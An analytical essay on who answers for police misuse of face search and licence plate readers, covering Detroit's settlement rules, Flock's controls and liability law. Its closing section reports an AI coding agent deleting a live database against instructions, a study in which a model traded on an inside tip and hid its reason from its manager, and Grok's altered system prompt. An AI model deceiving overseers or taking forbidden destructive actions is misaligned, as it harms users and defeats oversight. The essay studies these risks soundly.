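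Cities don't have qualified immunity, so a plaintiff who loses to an officer on that ground can, in theory, still win against the city. But in *Arrington-Bey v. City of Bedford Heights* (2017), the federal appeals court for Michigan and Kentucky held that a city can't be deliberately indifferent to a right that wasn't clearly established. A plaintiff there who blames poor training for a new kind of error can therefore lose to both the officer and the city because the right wasn't clearly established. This makes the November 2026 ruling for Alain Vizcay Osorio more important. If the law was clear enough to deny the detective immunity, it may also be clear enough for a claim that his city failed to train him.

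Osorio says Florence's department had a written policy that a match is only a lead. Under this test, such a policy helps his claim against the detective but weakens his claim against the city, which can say that its employee disobeyed. A plaintiff could answer that nobody enforced the policy, so the real custom was to ignore it. For plate readers, the log entries in which officers gave "LMAO" or "idk" as their reason would be useful evidence of such a custom. But a city that never reads its logs or reviews its false matches knows of fewer violations, which makes deliberate indifference harder to prove, whereas in Sweden the police's ignorance counted against them.

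Claims over deliberate misuse, such as an officer tracking his wife, are harder still because no city has a policy allowing it. A case like Marci Bakely's, in which the police chief tracked her, might have the best chance. If a chief has the final say over how his department uses its cameras, his decisions can count as the city's, though courts may well see the tracking as a private act. Some sheriff's offices are protected for a different reason. Plaintiffs can't claim damages from a state under Section 1983, and the Supreme Court has held that Alabama's sheriffs act for the state when they enforce the law.

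### Ordinary employers

Private employers face a simpler rule. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was not at fault. If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over on his route, the company pays. The usual reasons are that the company profits from the work, controls how employees do it, and can spread the cost through prices and insurance.

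If a store's security guard trusts a face match and makes a false arrest, the arrest would normally fall within this rule, because catching shoplifters is his job. Private snooping is harder to classify, and two American health care cases went opposite ways in 2014. A Walgreens pharmacist in Indiana looked up the prescription records of a woman who had a child with the pharmacist's husband. An appeals court upheld a verdict that made the company share liability for $1.44 million, because looking up records was the kind of work it employed her to do. In New York, a nurse at the Guthrie Clinic recognized a patient as her sister-in-law's boyfriend and texted the sister-in-law about his sexually transmitted disease. The state's highest court held that the clinic wasn't automatically liable for a disclosure the nurse made for personal reasons.

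In 2020, Britain's Supreme Court took a similar view to New York's. An auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons had put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The court held that Morrisons wasn't liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company and not doing his job.

The argument for the Indiana approach is stronger when the employee is a police officer. In 2018 the Indiana Supreme Court considered lawsuits by two women whom on-duty officers had sexually assaulted, one of them in Evansville. Cities are normally not liable for such acts because the officer is plainly acting for himself. The court let the claims proceed. It reasoned that a city gives its officers power over other people, and that abuse of this power is predictable. A woman whom an officer tracked with plate readers could make the same argument about his login, which he had only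 because of his job. But many states protect cities from ordinary injury claims. In Michigan, for instance, a city is generally immune when it carries out a government function such as policing.

The three approaches differ most in what someone has to prove:

| Approach | What makes the institution liable | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish data protection law | It lacked adequate measures to keep data use legal | The institution has to show that its measures were adequate |
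| US federal civil rights law | Its policy, custom or deliberate failure to train caused a violation | The victim has to prove all of it |
| Ordinary employer liability | An employee did wrong within the scope of the job | The victim has to prove the wrong, but no fault by the employer |

Ordinary employer liability would suit cases of careless reliance best, because the victim of a false arrest wouldn't need to reconstruct the department's training records. The Swedish approach suits unapproved use, where there may be no identifiable victim to sue. For private tracking, the institution's liability depends largely on whether a court sees the search as something the job made possible or as the officer's private act.

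### Duties that apply before anyone is harmed

An institution pays damages only after the harm is done and somebody sues. Lawmakers can also give institutions duties that regulators can enforce before misuse leads to a wrongful arrest or a stalking case.

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which member states had to write into national law by May 2018, requires police to log what happens to personal data in their automated systems. Whenever someone looks up or shares data, the log must make it possible to establish why and when, and as far as possible who did it and who received the data. Regulators can ask to see the logs. Police forces got extra time for older systems, in exceptional cases until May 2026.

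The duty to record recipients would in theory cover a case like that of the San Jose officer who sent a car's location to his cousin, but the record would miss the disclosure because he used his own phone. The duty also doesn't help when a department doesn't know that its employees are using an app. In that situation, the general duty to be able to show that data use is legal matters more. Sweden's police couldn't show that their Clearview searches were necessary, because nobody had assessed beforehand whether the searches were legal and the police knew little about how the app handled the photos.

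The EU's AI Act adds specific duties for "deployers", the organizations that use a high-risk AI system. Searching recorded images for a person's identity usually counts as high-risk. A police force that runs such searches must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and document each use in the case file. It needs approval from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours, except when it is first trying to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

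The word "solely" leaves a gap. Detroit police arrested Woodruff because of a face match and because a victim had picked her from a lineup. Unless courts require evidence independent of the match, a European force could make the same mistake and still comply with this rule.

The Act also bars anyone from acting on an identification unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Detroit already had three people look at Woodruff's match, so the rule will help only if "separately" means that the second person doesn't know what the first decided. Countries can also drop the requirement for police work, where it would matter most, if their law treats it as disproportionate.

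None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect days earlier postponed them. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), they now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as biometric identification and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems they were already using, so many face search systems may operate without these safeguards for years.

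American states have adopted narrower rules, many of them for license plate readers. Virginia's 2025 law requires police departments to report the misuse they find and to delete most plate scans after 21 days. Maryland's law on facial recognition, in force since October 2024, requires regular audits and forbids police to use a match as the only basis for probable cause. But Virginia's facial recognition rules for local and state police lapsed in July 2026.

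States can also act against institutions when no single officer did anything his department prohibited. In October 2025, California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for sharing plate reader data with police in other states, which he said a state law forbade. The city disagreed with his reading of the law. In the summer of 2025, the Illinois secretary of state announced that an audit had found Flock giving US border agents access to Illinois data in breach of state law. Disciplining individual officers would not have solved either problem, because the organizations had decided to share the data.

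### Many hands

These duties are easier to justify if institutions are to blame, and two well-known arguments suggest that they often are. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it's hard to say who is responsible for it. For example, almost everyone in the chain of approvals that led to Woodruff's arrest could blame someone else.

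Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether she contributed to the result and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her. Ignorance is no excuse if she should have known. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because a chief may have had little influence over a particular case. He also rejected blaming the organization as a whole, because that treats the person who objected the same as the person who caused the harm.

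So the problem of many hands is a weaker argument for institutional liability than it first appears. On Thompson's approach, the captain who approved the warrant request is responsible for not asking what linked Woodruff to the crime, no matter how many others also failed to ask. The individuals who decided that a lineup was enough confirmation are responsible for that decision. But US law rarely holds them liable. Under *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a supervisor is liable under Section 1983 only for his own misconduct, so a chief who merely left a bad procedure in place usually isn't liable.

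Institutional liability can address a kind of harm that Thompson's approach can't, one that results from several small faults, none serious enough to justify punishing anybody. If five reviewers are each slightly careless and a woman is jailed as a result, a fair penalty for each reviewer would be small, but her injury is large. Only the institution can compensate her in full, and only the institution can change how the five work together. Thompson moved in this direction in a 2014 article, which argued for making officials responsible for designing organizations that fail less often.

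### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which one person gets all the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots misjudged the situation. Public accounts focused on pilot error, but automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

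In a later case that involved AI directly, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The argument fits face search examiners fairly well. Choosing from 73 similar faces is a task that trained people often get wrong. If a department punished an examiner for a false match and kept the same procedure, he would be a crumple zone. The argument fits detectives less well because they can test the software's answer by checking an alibi or visiting the suspect. It doesn't fit deliberate misuse at all. An officer who runs 2,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend is in full control of the misuse, and the system works as designed.

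American cases also don't show operators taking much of the blame for false matches. The detective in Woodruff's case won, and the lead officer in Robert Dillon's case was promoted. So far, the person the police arrested has usually borne the consequences. Elish's warning may become more relevant if more judges deny immunity, as in Osorio's case. Damages claims would then fall mainly on the detective who signed the warrant application, while the examiner, the vendor and the chief would stay out of the lawsuit.

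### Who pays

Critics of institutional liability argue that it punishes the wrong people. Taxpayers funded Detroit's $300,000 settlement with Williams though they did nothing wrong, while the officer keeps his savings and perhaps his job. The Supreme Court barred punitive damages against cities under Section 1983 in *City of Newport v. Fact Concerts* (1981), partly because they would punish taxpayers for what officials did.

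Suing a police officer personally rarely makes the officer pay, because the employer nearly always covers the officer's share, whether or not the law requires it. *Police Indemnification* (2014), a study of civil rights cases by the law professor Joanna Schwartz, found that governments had paid about 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs received. A rule that only individuals are liable makes it harder for victims to win, and officers still rarely pay.

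The critics' point also concerns punishment more than compensation. A year before *Newport*, the Court argued in *Owen v. City of Independence* that it is fairer to spread the cost of an injury among the public, who benefit from the city's services, than to leave it with the victim. Williams spent about thirty hours in a cell, and $300,000 spread across a large city costs each resident less than a dollar.

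Payments from public funds are a much less convincing deterrent. The Swedish fine came to about 76 kronor, or under €8, for each police employee. Because the police are a state agency and the fine goes to the state, the money only moved from one public account to another. No police manager lost anything personally, and the people whose photos went to Clearview received none of the money. A bigger fine might get more attention from police leaders, but it would also take more money from policing.

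The orders that came with the fine are harder to dismiss because they put the work on the people who run the institution, not on taxpayers. The authority has to train its police and tell people that employees uploaded photos of their faces, and it can't pay to avoid either. Few American victims of improper searches are told that they were searched.

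## Which institutional controls prevent misuse, and what do they cost?

Fines and damages come only after misuse, so institutions also need controls that prevent it. The face search rules Detroit accepted when it settled with Robert Williams are a useful example because the full text is public and a court can enforce it. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* calls them the best in the nation, though the ACLU would prefer that police not use the technology at all.

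### Detroit's Directive 307.5

Most of the rules are in Manual Directive 307.5, attached to the order the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan entered in June 2024. Under the directive, detectives can't run face searches themselves. They send the photo, the incident number and the type of crime to the Crime Intelligence Unit, where an examiner decides whether to search. Only people whose jobs require it get an account, and nobody may run face searches on a mobile device. These rules would make it hard for a patrol officer to look up strangers, as the officer in Evansville did. They do much less to stop an examiner who wants to look up his ex-wife, although the department must randomly check whether users comply.

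A detective needs reasonable suspicion that the search will help an active investigation into a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion (a break-in by someone armed, or while somebody is home). Williams was arrested over watches stolen from a shop, and an examiner would now have to refuse that search. The limit makes sense because a false match can put an innocent person in jail whatever the crime, while solving a theft brings much less benefit than solving one of the listed crimes. The directive also forbids searches based solely on someone's politics, religion or attendance at a lawful event. The department must report any such search to the mayor, the police board and the leaders of the city council within 24 hours.

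Before searching, the examiner fills in a vetting form with the requester's name and rank, the crime, the pictured person's probable role in it, and the quality of the image. The examiner must refuse if the requester is unidentified or hasn't confirmed his training, if the crime isn't on the list, if there is no reasonable suspicion that the person was involved, or if the image is unsuitable. But the directive doesn't define "unsuitable", for example by setting a minimum number of pixels between the eyes or excluding partly covered faces. An examiner could therefore still accept an image like the one in Porcha Woodruff's case, where the woman's hat hid part of her face.

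Searches start in a police photo collection that includes mug shots. A unit supervisor must approve any request to search the state's much larger database, which produced the false match with Williams's driver's license. Larger databases contain better look-alikes, so this limit probably prevents some false matches.

If the examiner finds a lead, a second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on it. The lead report must show the original photo and any edited version, and list everything about the photo that could make the result less reliable. The detective must attach the report to any warrant request and, if prosecutors file charges, give them the report and the vetting form. Defense lawyers may then get the forms from prosecutors. These disclosure rules target the kind of concealment alleged in Cleveland, where a detective told a judge about an "identification" without mentioning the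 face search.

The most important rules concern what happens after the lead. A detective can't request a warrant based only on a lead and a lineup. A supervisor must find independent, reliable evidence against the suspect before there can be a photo lineup at all, and two commanders must approve an arrest or warrant request in writing. The lineup rules also target specific mistakes:

- The witness must have seen the culprit in person. The one who picked out Williams had only watched the store's video.
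- The photos must date from around the time of the crime. Woodruff's was eight years old.
- The lineup can't include the photo that the face search returned.

The directive's penalty of dismissal for any violation is aimed at deliberate misuse, but it extends to an examiner who leaves a box on the form blank. The department must also investigate whether the violation was a crime.

Most of these rules wouldn't have helped in Woodruff's case. Carjacking is a robbery, the detective had good reason to suspect the woman in the video, and the match received the required approvals. The case should have stopped at the lineup, because nothing except her face connected Woodruff to the crime. The detective would then have had to follow up on the name Trinidad.

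Other departments have similar policies without this rule. The Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2025), a model policy for police in that state, requires a written request, the chief's approval, a second examiner and an annual audit. It also includes checking whether the person was in custody or dead when the crime happened, a sensible step that Detroit doesn't spell out. But its examples of corroborating evidence include "eyewitness identification procedures", so a detective could follow the policy and still arrest someone based only on a facial recognition lead and a lineup.

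Warnings alone are a weak control. In a letter to the state police, the ACLU of Maryland notes that police had been warned not to rely on a match alone in most of the known wrongful arrests. Detroit's lead report also carries a long warning, but the city's rules prevent a detective who ignores it from getting a warrant request approved.

### What makes a second reviewer independent

An examiner, an analyst and a manager all approved the match with Woodruff in 2023. Detroit police already required three approvals by then. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all*, they said that they wrote a policy with "three independent sign offs" after Williams's arrest. Biometric Update dates the department's first face recognition policy slightly earlier, to 2019. The settlement also requires three approvals.

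Three approvals add little protection if the second and third reviewers start from the first one's answer. Detroit's directive requires the examiner to "corroborate this lead with at least one other examiner", and under Kentucky's model policy the first examiner hands over the images for a second comparison. Neither requires that the second examiner not know the first one's conclusion. Detroit does have a similar rule for lineups, where the officer showing the photos mustn't know which person is the suspect. Its examiners should likewise not know each other's opinions before making their own comparisons.

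A blind reviewer would need to be free to say that nobody on the candidate list matches, and a disagreement with the original choice would end the lead. Ideally, the reviewer wouldn't work for the person who made that choice.

Blind review has a limit, though, because a good look-alike tends to fool everyone. Suppose that 30% of false matches are such close look-alikes that any reviewer accepts them 90% of the time, and that reviewers accept the other 70% only 5% of the time. Each reviewer then accepts about 30% of false matches overall, as in the earlier example, but the chance that all three accept one is no longer about 3%. It is

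0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.05³ ≈ 22%

Blind review of face matches catches nearly all the poor matches but lets through most of the close ones. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as an alibi or phone records, works better. People who look at the same two photos tend to make the same mistake, while phone records don't depend on appearance. To use invented figures, if checking an alibi or phone records clears an innocent person four times out of five, one reviewer plus that check lets through only about 6% of false matches.

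A useful test of whether evidence is independent is whether it would probably still point to this person if the match were wrong. A lineup pick would, because a falsely matched person looks like the culprit, so it isn't independent. Phone location data wouldn't, because a look-alike's phone is no more likely than anyone else's to have been at the scene. Detroit's form doesn't quite require this test. A detective could tick its "Witness Statements" box because the victim described a slim woman, so the two commanders would have to ask what the victim said that pointed to this particular woman.

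### Eleven controls and five cases

Detroit's chain of approvals is designed for a tool that its police rarely use. Other tools need other controls, and the best way to compare them is to ask what each would have done in cases where the facts are fairly clear. "Stopped" means the control, working as intended, would have prevented the misuse. "Detected later" means somebody would have learned of the misuse after a search or an arrest.

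| Control | Evansville | Sharonville | Dallas | New York fire marshal | Woodruff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named accounts | Detected later | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Access by role | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Case number checked against the case system | Missed | Stopped, unless he borrowed a real number | Missed | Stopped | Missed |
| Approval before sensitive searches | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
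| Rate limits | Detected later | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Alerts on repeated targets | Detected later | Detected later | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Suspension of access after an alert | Stopped partway | Stopped partway | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Outside auditors | Detected later | Detected later | Missed | Detected later | Detected later |
| Notice to people searched | Detected later | Detected later | Missed | Detected later | Missed |
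| Not buying the tool | Stopped | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Stopped |
| Independent evidence before an arrest | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Stopped |

These are judgments, and some could go the other way.

Named accounts make most other controls possible, though they don't stop anyone by themselves. In Evansville they let commanders compare one officer's searches with his work, but in Sharonville the lieutenant searched under his own name for 16 months and nobody noticed. Sharing a password defeats them. In Louisville, a federal drug agent used a detective's login for immigration searches, and WDRB reports that the detective's lawyer described sharing the password as part of routine cooperation between agencies.

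Limiting access by role would have worked in Evansville if only a few examiners could search, as in Detroit. It works less well for plate readers, which patrol officers use all the time. The sheriff in Albany County, New York, removed access for everyone below supervisor after a scandal, but the man in Sharonville was a lieutenant and would presumably have kept his access under that rule.

Access rules also have to be built into the software. In Dayton, Ohio, city policy limited how police could use plate reader data, but a former commander never set up the safeguards restricting access. Various agencies ran 7,100 searches that cited immigration, according to WYSU (2026). "It's not a system issue, it's an us issue," the police chief said. He was right about who made the mistake, but having the restrictions on by default would have made it much less likely.

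Clearview requires a case entry, according to FindBiometrics' *Indiana Cop Used Clearview AI to Perform Searches Unrelated to Casework*. Checking that the case exists and is open wouldn't have stopped the Evansville officer, who used a real one, and the Sharonville lieutenant could have done the same. The check might have worked better in New York, because the fire department's own case system shouldn't have had a case matching the Columbia protest, unless the department counts helping the police as a case.

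The check is weakest when the person being searched for is named in a real case file. In Goodyear, Arizona, an officer resigned during an investigation, and later reporting showed that he had searched for a female crime victim's plates 36 times, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. Her name would presumably have matched a valid case number.

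Requiring approval would have forced the Evansville officer to show somebody a stranger's social media photo and explain what it had to do with the case. Approval wouldn't have helped in Sharonville, because ordinary plate searches are too common for a supervisor to approve one by one. In New York, both the detective and the marshal seemed comfortable with the arrangement, and their supervisors may have been too.

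Rate limits mainly stop obsessive searching, but one search can be enough to find someone. Suppose an officer needed permission to search for the same plate more than four times in any 90 days. The Shively officer accused of 2,048 searches on two cars could have run only 16 of them without permission. The Sharonville lieutenant, who ran 29 searches over 488 days, could still have run 24 by spacing them out.

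Alerts on repeated targets catch the lieutenant because they count searches instead of blocking them, and he wouldn't know the threshold. The Shively officer averaged about 16 searches a day, so a live alert set at five would probably have gone off on the first day. His department turned on Flock's auditing tool only after he had been searching for months, and it immediately flagged about 1,200 searches of one plate and more than 800 of the other, WDRB reports. An alert that automatically suspended his access would have prevented most of the searches. For face search, the software would have to compare the probe images with each other to detect repeated searches for the same person, which it is well equipped to do.

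Outside auditing is the only control in the table that would have some effect in four of the five cases, but only if the auditors read more than the search log. In New York they would also have to read the fire department's log or ask how the detective got the student's name. In Woodruff's case they would have to read the arrest file, and by then she would already have been jailed. Auditors also need time. The Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, says the lawsuit showed that audits can't work when the teams assigned to them are understaffed.

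Telling people that an officer has searched for them is a powerful control because they know things that an auditor doesn't, such as that the officer is an ex-boyfriend. Evansville's police notified all nine people the officer had searched for, according to PASS Program's *Evansville officer abused Clearview AI technology* (2024), but only after they had caught him. Notice after every search would have exposed him sooner. It would also warn fugitives, so departments would have to delay it until a case closed, and an officer who was stalking someone could try to keep his case open to put off the notice.

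Not buying the tool is the simplest control and stops three of the five cases, but not those in Dallas and New York. Dallas had no contract with Clearview, and New York's police had restricted their own face searches to arrest and parole photos. Officers in both cities still used Clearview, through free trials or another agency's access.

None of the controls in the Dallas column work, because each depends on the department having some power over an account, a log or a request. Dallas could have blocked the app on city phones, but not on officers' own. The city probably did something more useful later, when it bought Clearview's software and set up an official way to use it, for violent crimes and imminent threats only. A detective makes a request, an analyst with FBI training runs the approved search, and a second analyst reviews the results, according to the Dallas Observer (2025). A detective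 who can get a search legitimately has less reason to download an app. The drawback is that the city now has a tool it might have preferred to do without.

### What the controls cost

Getting from a photo to an arrest in Detroit takes at least five people besides the detective: two examiners, their supervisor and two commanders. There seem to be no published figures on how long this takes. Detroit runs nine searches a year, so the staff time hardly matters.

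If a second person spent two minutes approving each of the 115,578 Flock plate-reader searches in Atlanta's audit, the work would take about 3,850 hours, or roughly two people working full time for a year. Officers would also lose their chance to catch a car that is still nearby. Langley says Flock detected over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars in July alone. Flock is promoting its product, and some of those people and cars would have turned up anyway, but a delay would still matter in some cases. If only the most intrusive 2% of searches needed approval, such as those covering the whole country, one person working full time could review them in less than five weeks, even at five minutes each.

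Small departments have a harder time staffing these controls. Sharonville leases 24 cameras, and a force of that size may not have two trained face examiners or anyone to audit the chief. A shared regional unit could provide both the examiners and the audits.

A strict process may also reduce legitimate use. Detroit police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to Lengel (2026), in *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down*. That implies about 100 searches in 2023. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police board, welcomed the drop, telling BridgeDetroit that the board wants the technology reserved for a last resort. The rules may have filtered out weak requests, or detectives may be avoiding a tool that could get them fired over a mistake. Without data on how many searches led to convictions, nobody can say whether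 the drop left violent crimes unsolved, or how many.

Dallas's experience suggests that requiring approval for facial recognition searches doesn't have to suppress their use. After the official rollout in October 2024, police approved 94 requests and got leads in 34 cases, according to Dallas Observer's *Dallas Police Ramping Up Use of Facial Recognition Tech for Case Solving*. Detroit got one lead from nine searches. Dallas's higher rate may not reflect better work, because Clearview's database is so large that it will nearly always contain someone who resembles the person police are looking for. Neither city has published how many of its leads were wrong.

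Controls on one agency can also move the work to another. New York's police limited the photos that their detectives could search, but a detective had the fire department run a search. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), revised in February, still describes a search of the same limited photos. The fire department says that approved marshals have access to Clearview, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. After the case collapsed, the Legal Aid Society (2025) sued the fire department for its Clearview contract and policies, and asked the city's Department of Investigation to investigate the police's apparent violations, as Amsterdam News (2025) reports.

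A department can close most of this gap by regulating the use of face matches as well as the search tool. It could bar detectives from using a match from any source without the forms and approvals required for an internal one. Detroit places some similar limits on searches it runs for outside agencies. The agency needs a formal agreement, a case number and a crime on Detroit's list, and Detroit must stop taking requests from any agency that breaks the rules.

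Approval by habit is the hardest drawback to measure. A supervisor who has approved fifty good requests will probably read the next one less carefully. Dallas denied four requests, some because the crime wasn't serious enough. If that figure covers the same period as the 94 approvals, which isn't certain, the denial rate was about 4%. This could mean detectives knew the rules or reviewers were lenient. Detroit's board gets weekly figures on searches, crimes and leads, but the directive doesn't require the department to report how many requests the examiners refused. The board therefore can't tell whether vetting ever prevents a search.

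The Detroit Police Department's report of no violations in 2025 is weak evidence that the rules work, because there were only nine searches. Even if a quarter of searches broke the rules on average, there would be about a one in thirteen chance that none of the nine did. An easy test would be to send the examiners a few fake requests each year, with a crime that isn't on the list or a photo too blurry to use, and count how many they refuse.

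### What vendors and departments have changed

Flock has announced most of the recent changes to plate readers, and it is easy to confuse an announcement with a result.

| Flock's change | Status in early December 2026 | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block searches with forbidden terms | In use since June 2025 | Officers got past them by typing "hehehe" |
| A menu of offense types | Required for searches since December 2025 | Nothing published |
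| Audit Assistance, which flags unusual searches | Compulsory by the end of the year | Several arrests, but no estimate of how many misusers it misses |
| A code tying each search to a case | Compulsory by the end of the year, except in emergencies | "Promising" results, according to Flock, without figures |
| Automatic suspension of flagged users | Promised, with no clear date | Nothing yet |
| Plate data deleted after seven days by default | Existing customers keep their current periods | Nothing on misuse |

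Only the filters have had a clear test, and the ACLU describes how they failed it. The menu of offense types makes logs tidier, and Thomas (2025), in *Offense Type Dropdown*, writes for Flock that the company wanted easier compliance "without adding friction to every day workflows". A little friction is useful here, even if avoiding it is reasonable for most software. An officer who has to stop and invent a crime has a moment to reconsider, and he leaves a false statement that an investigator can check.

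Automatic suspension could prevent more misuse than anything else on the list, but it is also the least certain to be introduced. Langley wrote in a post that Flock will introduce it, while The Inquirer reported the same day that the company was still considering it. It will also sometimes suspend people doing legitimate work. A detective searching repeatedly for a kidnapper's car can have a search pattern much like a stalker's, and if the only administrator is asleep, the detective may lose access during an urgent search. A department could avoid this by letting an on-duty supervisor restore access and having someone outside the chain of command review that decision the next day.

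Shorter data retention limits how much of his ex-wife's past movements an officer can reconstruct, but it does little to stop him from finding out where she is now. It also protects drivers from other kinds of surveillance. Agencies can override the default and keep data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves.

Police departments have mostly acted after a scandal. Louisville's police now require an offense code for every Flock license plate search, block immigration searches by any agency and have tightened their ban on sharing passwords (Watkins, 2025). In Columbus, Ohio, a USA Today database showed that an officer had searched for one vehicle more than 200 times. The mayor suspended the whole Flock system in September 2026 (WYSU, 2026) and promised a full independent audit (Columbus Navigator). The next day, the police issued a new directive that limits plate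 data to seven days. Suspending the system because of one officer takes it away from every officer, but it gives the rest of the force a reason to care what their colleagues do.

Some cities have left Flock. Tempe and Cave Creek, in Arizona, ended their contracts on the same day in August, and Gioino reports that many places around Cincinnati have paused or canceled theirs. Denver chose a competitor without nationwide search because it worried that federal agents could use Flock's system for immigration arrests, according to The Marshall Project (2026). That should reduce the number of outsiders who can search Denver's cameras, but it presumably doesn't stop a Denver officer from looking up an ex-girlfriend. WKBW reports that several cities that canceled Flock have signed with Axon, another police technology company. Flock's new rules don't apply to Axon's system. Max Isaacs of the Policing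 Project argues that the law should require such safeguards rather than leave them to one company, and Langley himself wants states to mandate audits for all police technology.

As the year-end deadlines approach, agencies are turning on Audit Assistance at different times, so researchers with access to the logs could compare how often officers searched repeatedly for the same plate before and after each agency switched it on. The comparison should be within each agency, because those that adopted the tool voluntarily are probably more careful than the others. If repeated searches fall sharply once officers know about the tool, and cases don't take longer to solve, that would be much better evidence that the tool works than a count of arrests.

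## What changes when the tool is a general-purpose AI model?

Face searches and plate readers are easier to police than a chatbot because each does one thing. A plate search has a plate, a time and a stated reason, and a reviewer knows roughly what a proper one looks like. A general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, can summarize a case file, write software or draft a personal message. Some employers also use AI agents, which are models connected to other software to carry out multi-step tasks.

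### Why the log is harder to read

Suppose an officer asks a chatbot to research a woman and work out when she is likely to be home. He might be planning to serve a summons, or he might be stalking her. A department can flag anyone who looks up the same car five times in 90 days, but a chatbot has no field identifying the target. The officer can also spread his questions over several conversations that each look harmless.

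In one way a chatbot log is the better record, because it contains whole sentences where a plate reader's log might contain "idk". An employer could also have another AI model read every conversation, which would cost far too much with human reviewers. But employees ask chatbots about their health, or how to complain about their boss. If they know that the employer reads everything, some will switch to an app on their own phones, where the employer has no log of their conversations.

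An agent also lets one employee do work that used to take many. The Shively officer allegedly ran 2,048 plate searches in four months. If his department had connected an agent to its plate readers, he could have told it once to search for one car's plate every ten minutes, and it would have run 4,320 searches in 30 days. A reviewer who counted instructions would find only one, so counting the agent's searches would work better. But honest detectives would use agents too, so a few thousand searches might no longer look unusual. An employee who can do everything with an agent never has to ask a colleague who might refuse or report him.

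AI agents sometimes take steps that nobody asked for. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. If a police officer's AI agent ran a forbidden search during a permitted task, a log that recorded only the officer's login would make it look as though the officer had chosen to run it.

### Instruction or choice

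To tell an operator's request from an agent's own step, an institution needs several records:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The operator's instructions, word for word | Whether the person asked for the step |
| Standing instructions from the employer or vendor | Whether the way they set up the agent led to it |
| Documents and web pages the agent read | Whether an outsider had planted an instruction there |
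| Each action, marked as the agent's | What the agent did, and with whose access |
| Approvals | Whether a person saw the step before it happened |

If the officer asked for the forbidden search, he is as responsible as if he had typed it. If the agent proposed the search and he approved it without reading it, that is careless reliance. If he never saw the search, most of the fault lies with whoever gave the agent access to a database it didn't need. Vague instructions are harder to judge. An officer who tells an agent to find a man's address "whatever it takes" hasn't asked for an illegal search, but his wording allows one, and perhaps he meant it to. A sensible rule would hold him responsible for any step a competent officer would have expected the instruction to produce.

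Reviewers can't settle the question from the agent's own account of what happened. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model acting as a stock trader traded on an inside tip, even though the company disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason from its manager. Martin and Mercer caution that this needn't involve anything like human intent. Either way, the records have to come from separate software that the agent can't edit. Employees also have a reason to mislead reviewers, since "the agent did it" is a plausible excuse once agents are known to misbehave.

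Some researchers would treat the model itself as an insider. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) call the risk from misaligned AI "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff. They point out that AI models now work on classified US military networks, while most government rules on insider threats define an insider as a person. They want agencies to test models in the setting where they will be used, monitor them continuously and block harmful actions promptly.

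Comparing an AI model to an employee is useful for monitoring, because a leak can do the same damage whether an employee or a model causes it. The comparison is much less useful for accountability, because an agency can cut off a model's access but can't deter it with the loss of a pension or make it compensate anyone. Someone still has to answer for giving the model access.

### Grok's altered instructions

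On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling people on the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. Somebody had changed its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a chatbot before users type anything. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorized change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy. According to Neowin, the company said the change had bypassed its review process but did not say who had made it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI also did not say what happened to the staff involved.

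xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed an employee for an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident it promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and to publish Grok's system prompts so that anyone could check them.

Outsiders have only xAI's word that the May change to Grok's system prompt was unauthorized. Musk himself had made claims about South Africa similar to Grok's, so there was reason to want more evidence. The company could have published the edit history, with names removed, to show when the change was made and which approvals it lacked. Even if xAI's account is correct, the employee should answer to xAI for breaking its rules, and xAI should answer to the public for a system that let one person change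 what Grok told everyone on X. An officer who misuses a plate reader usually harms a few people he knows, but a system prompt affects every user at once.

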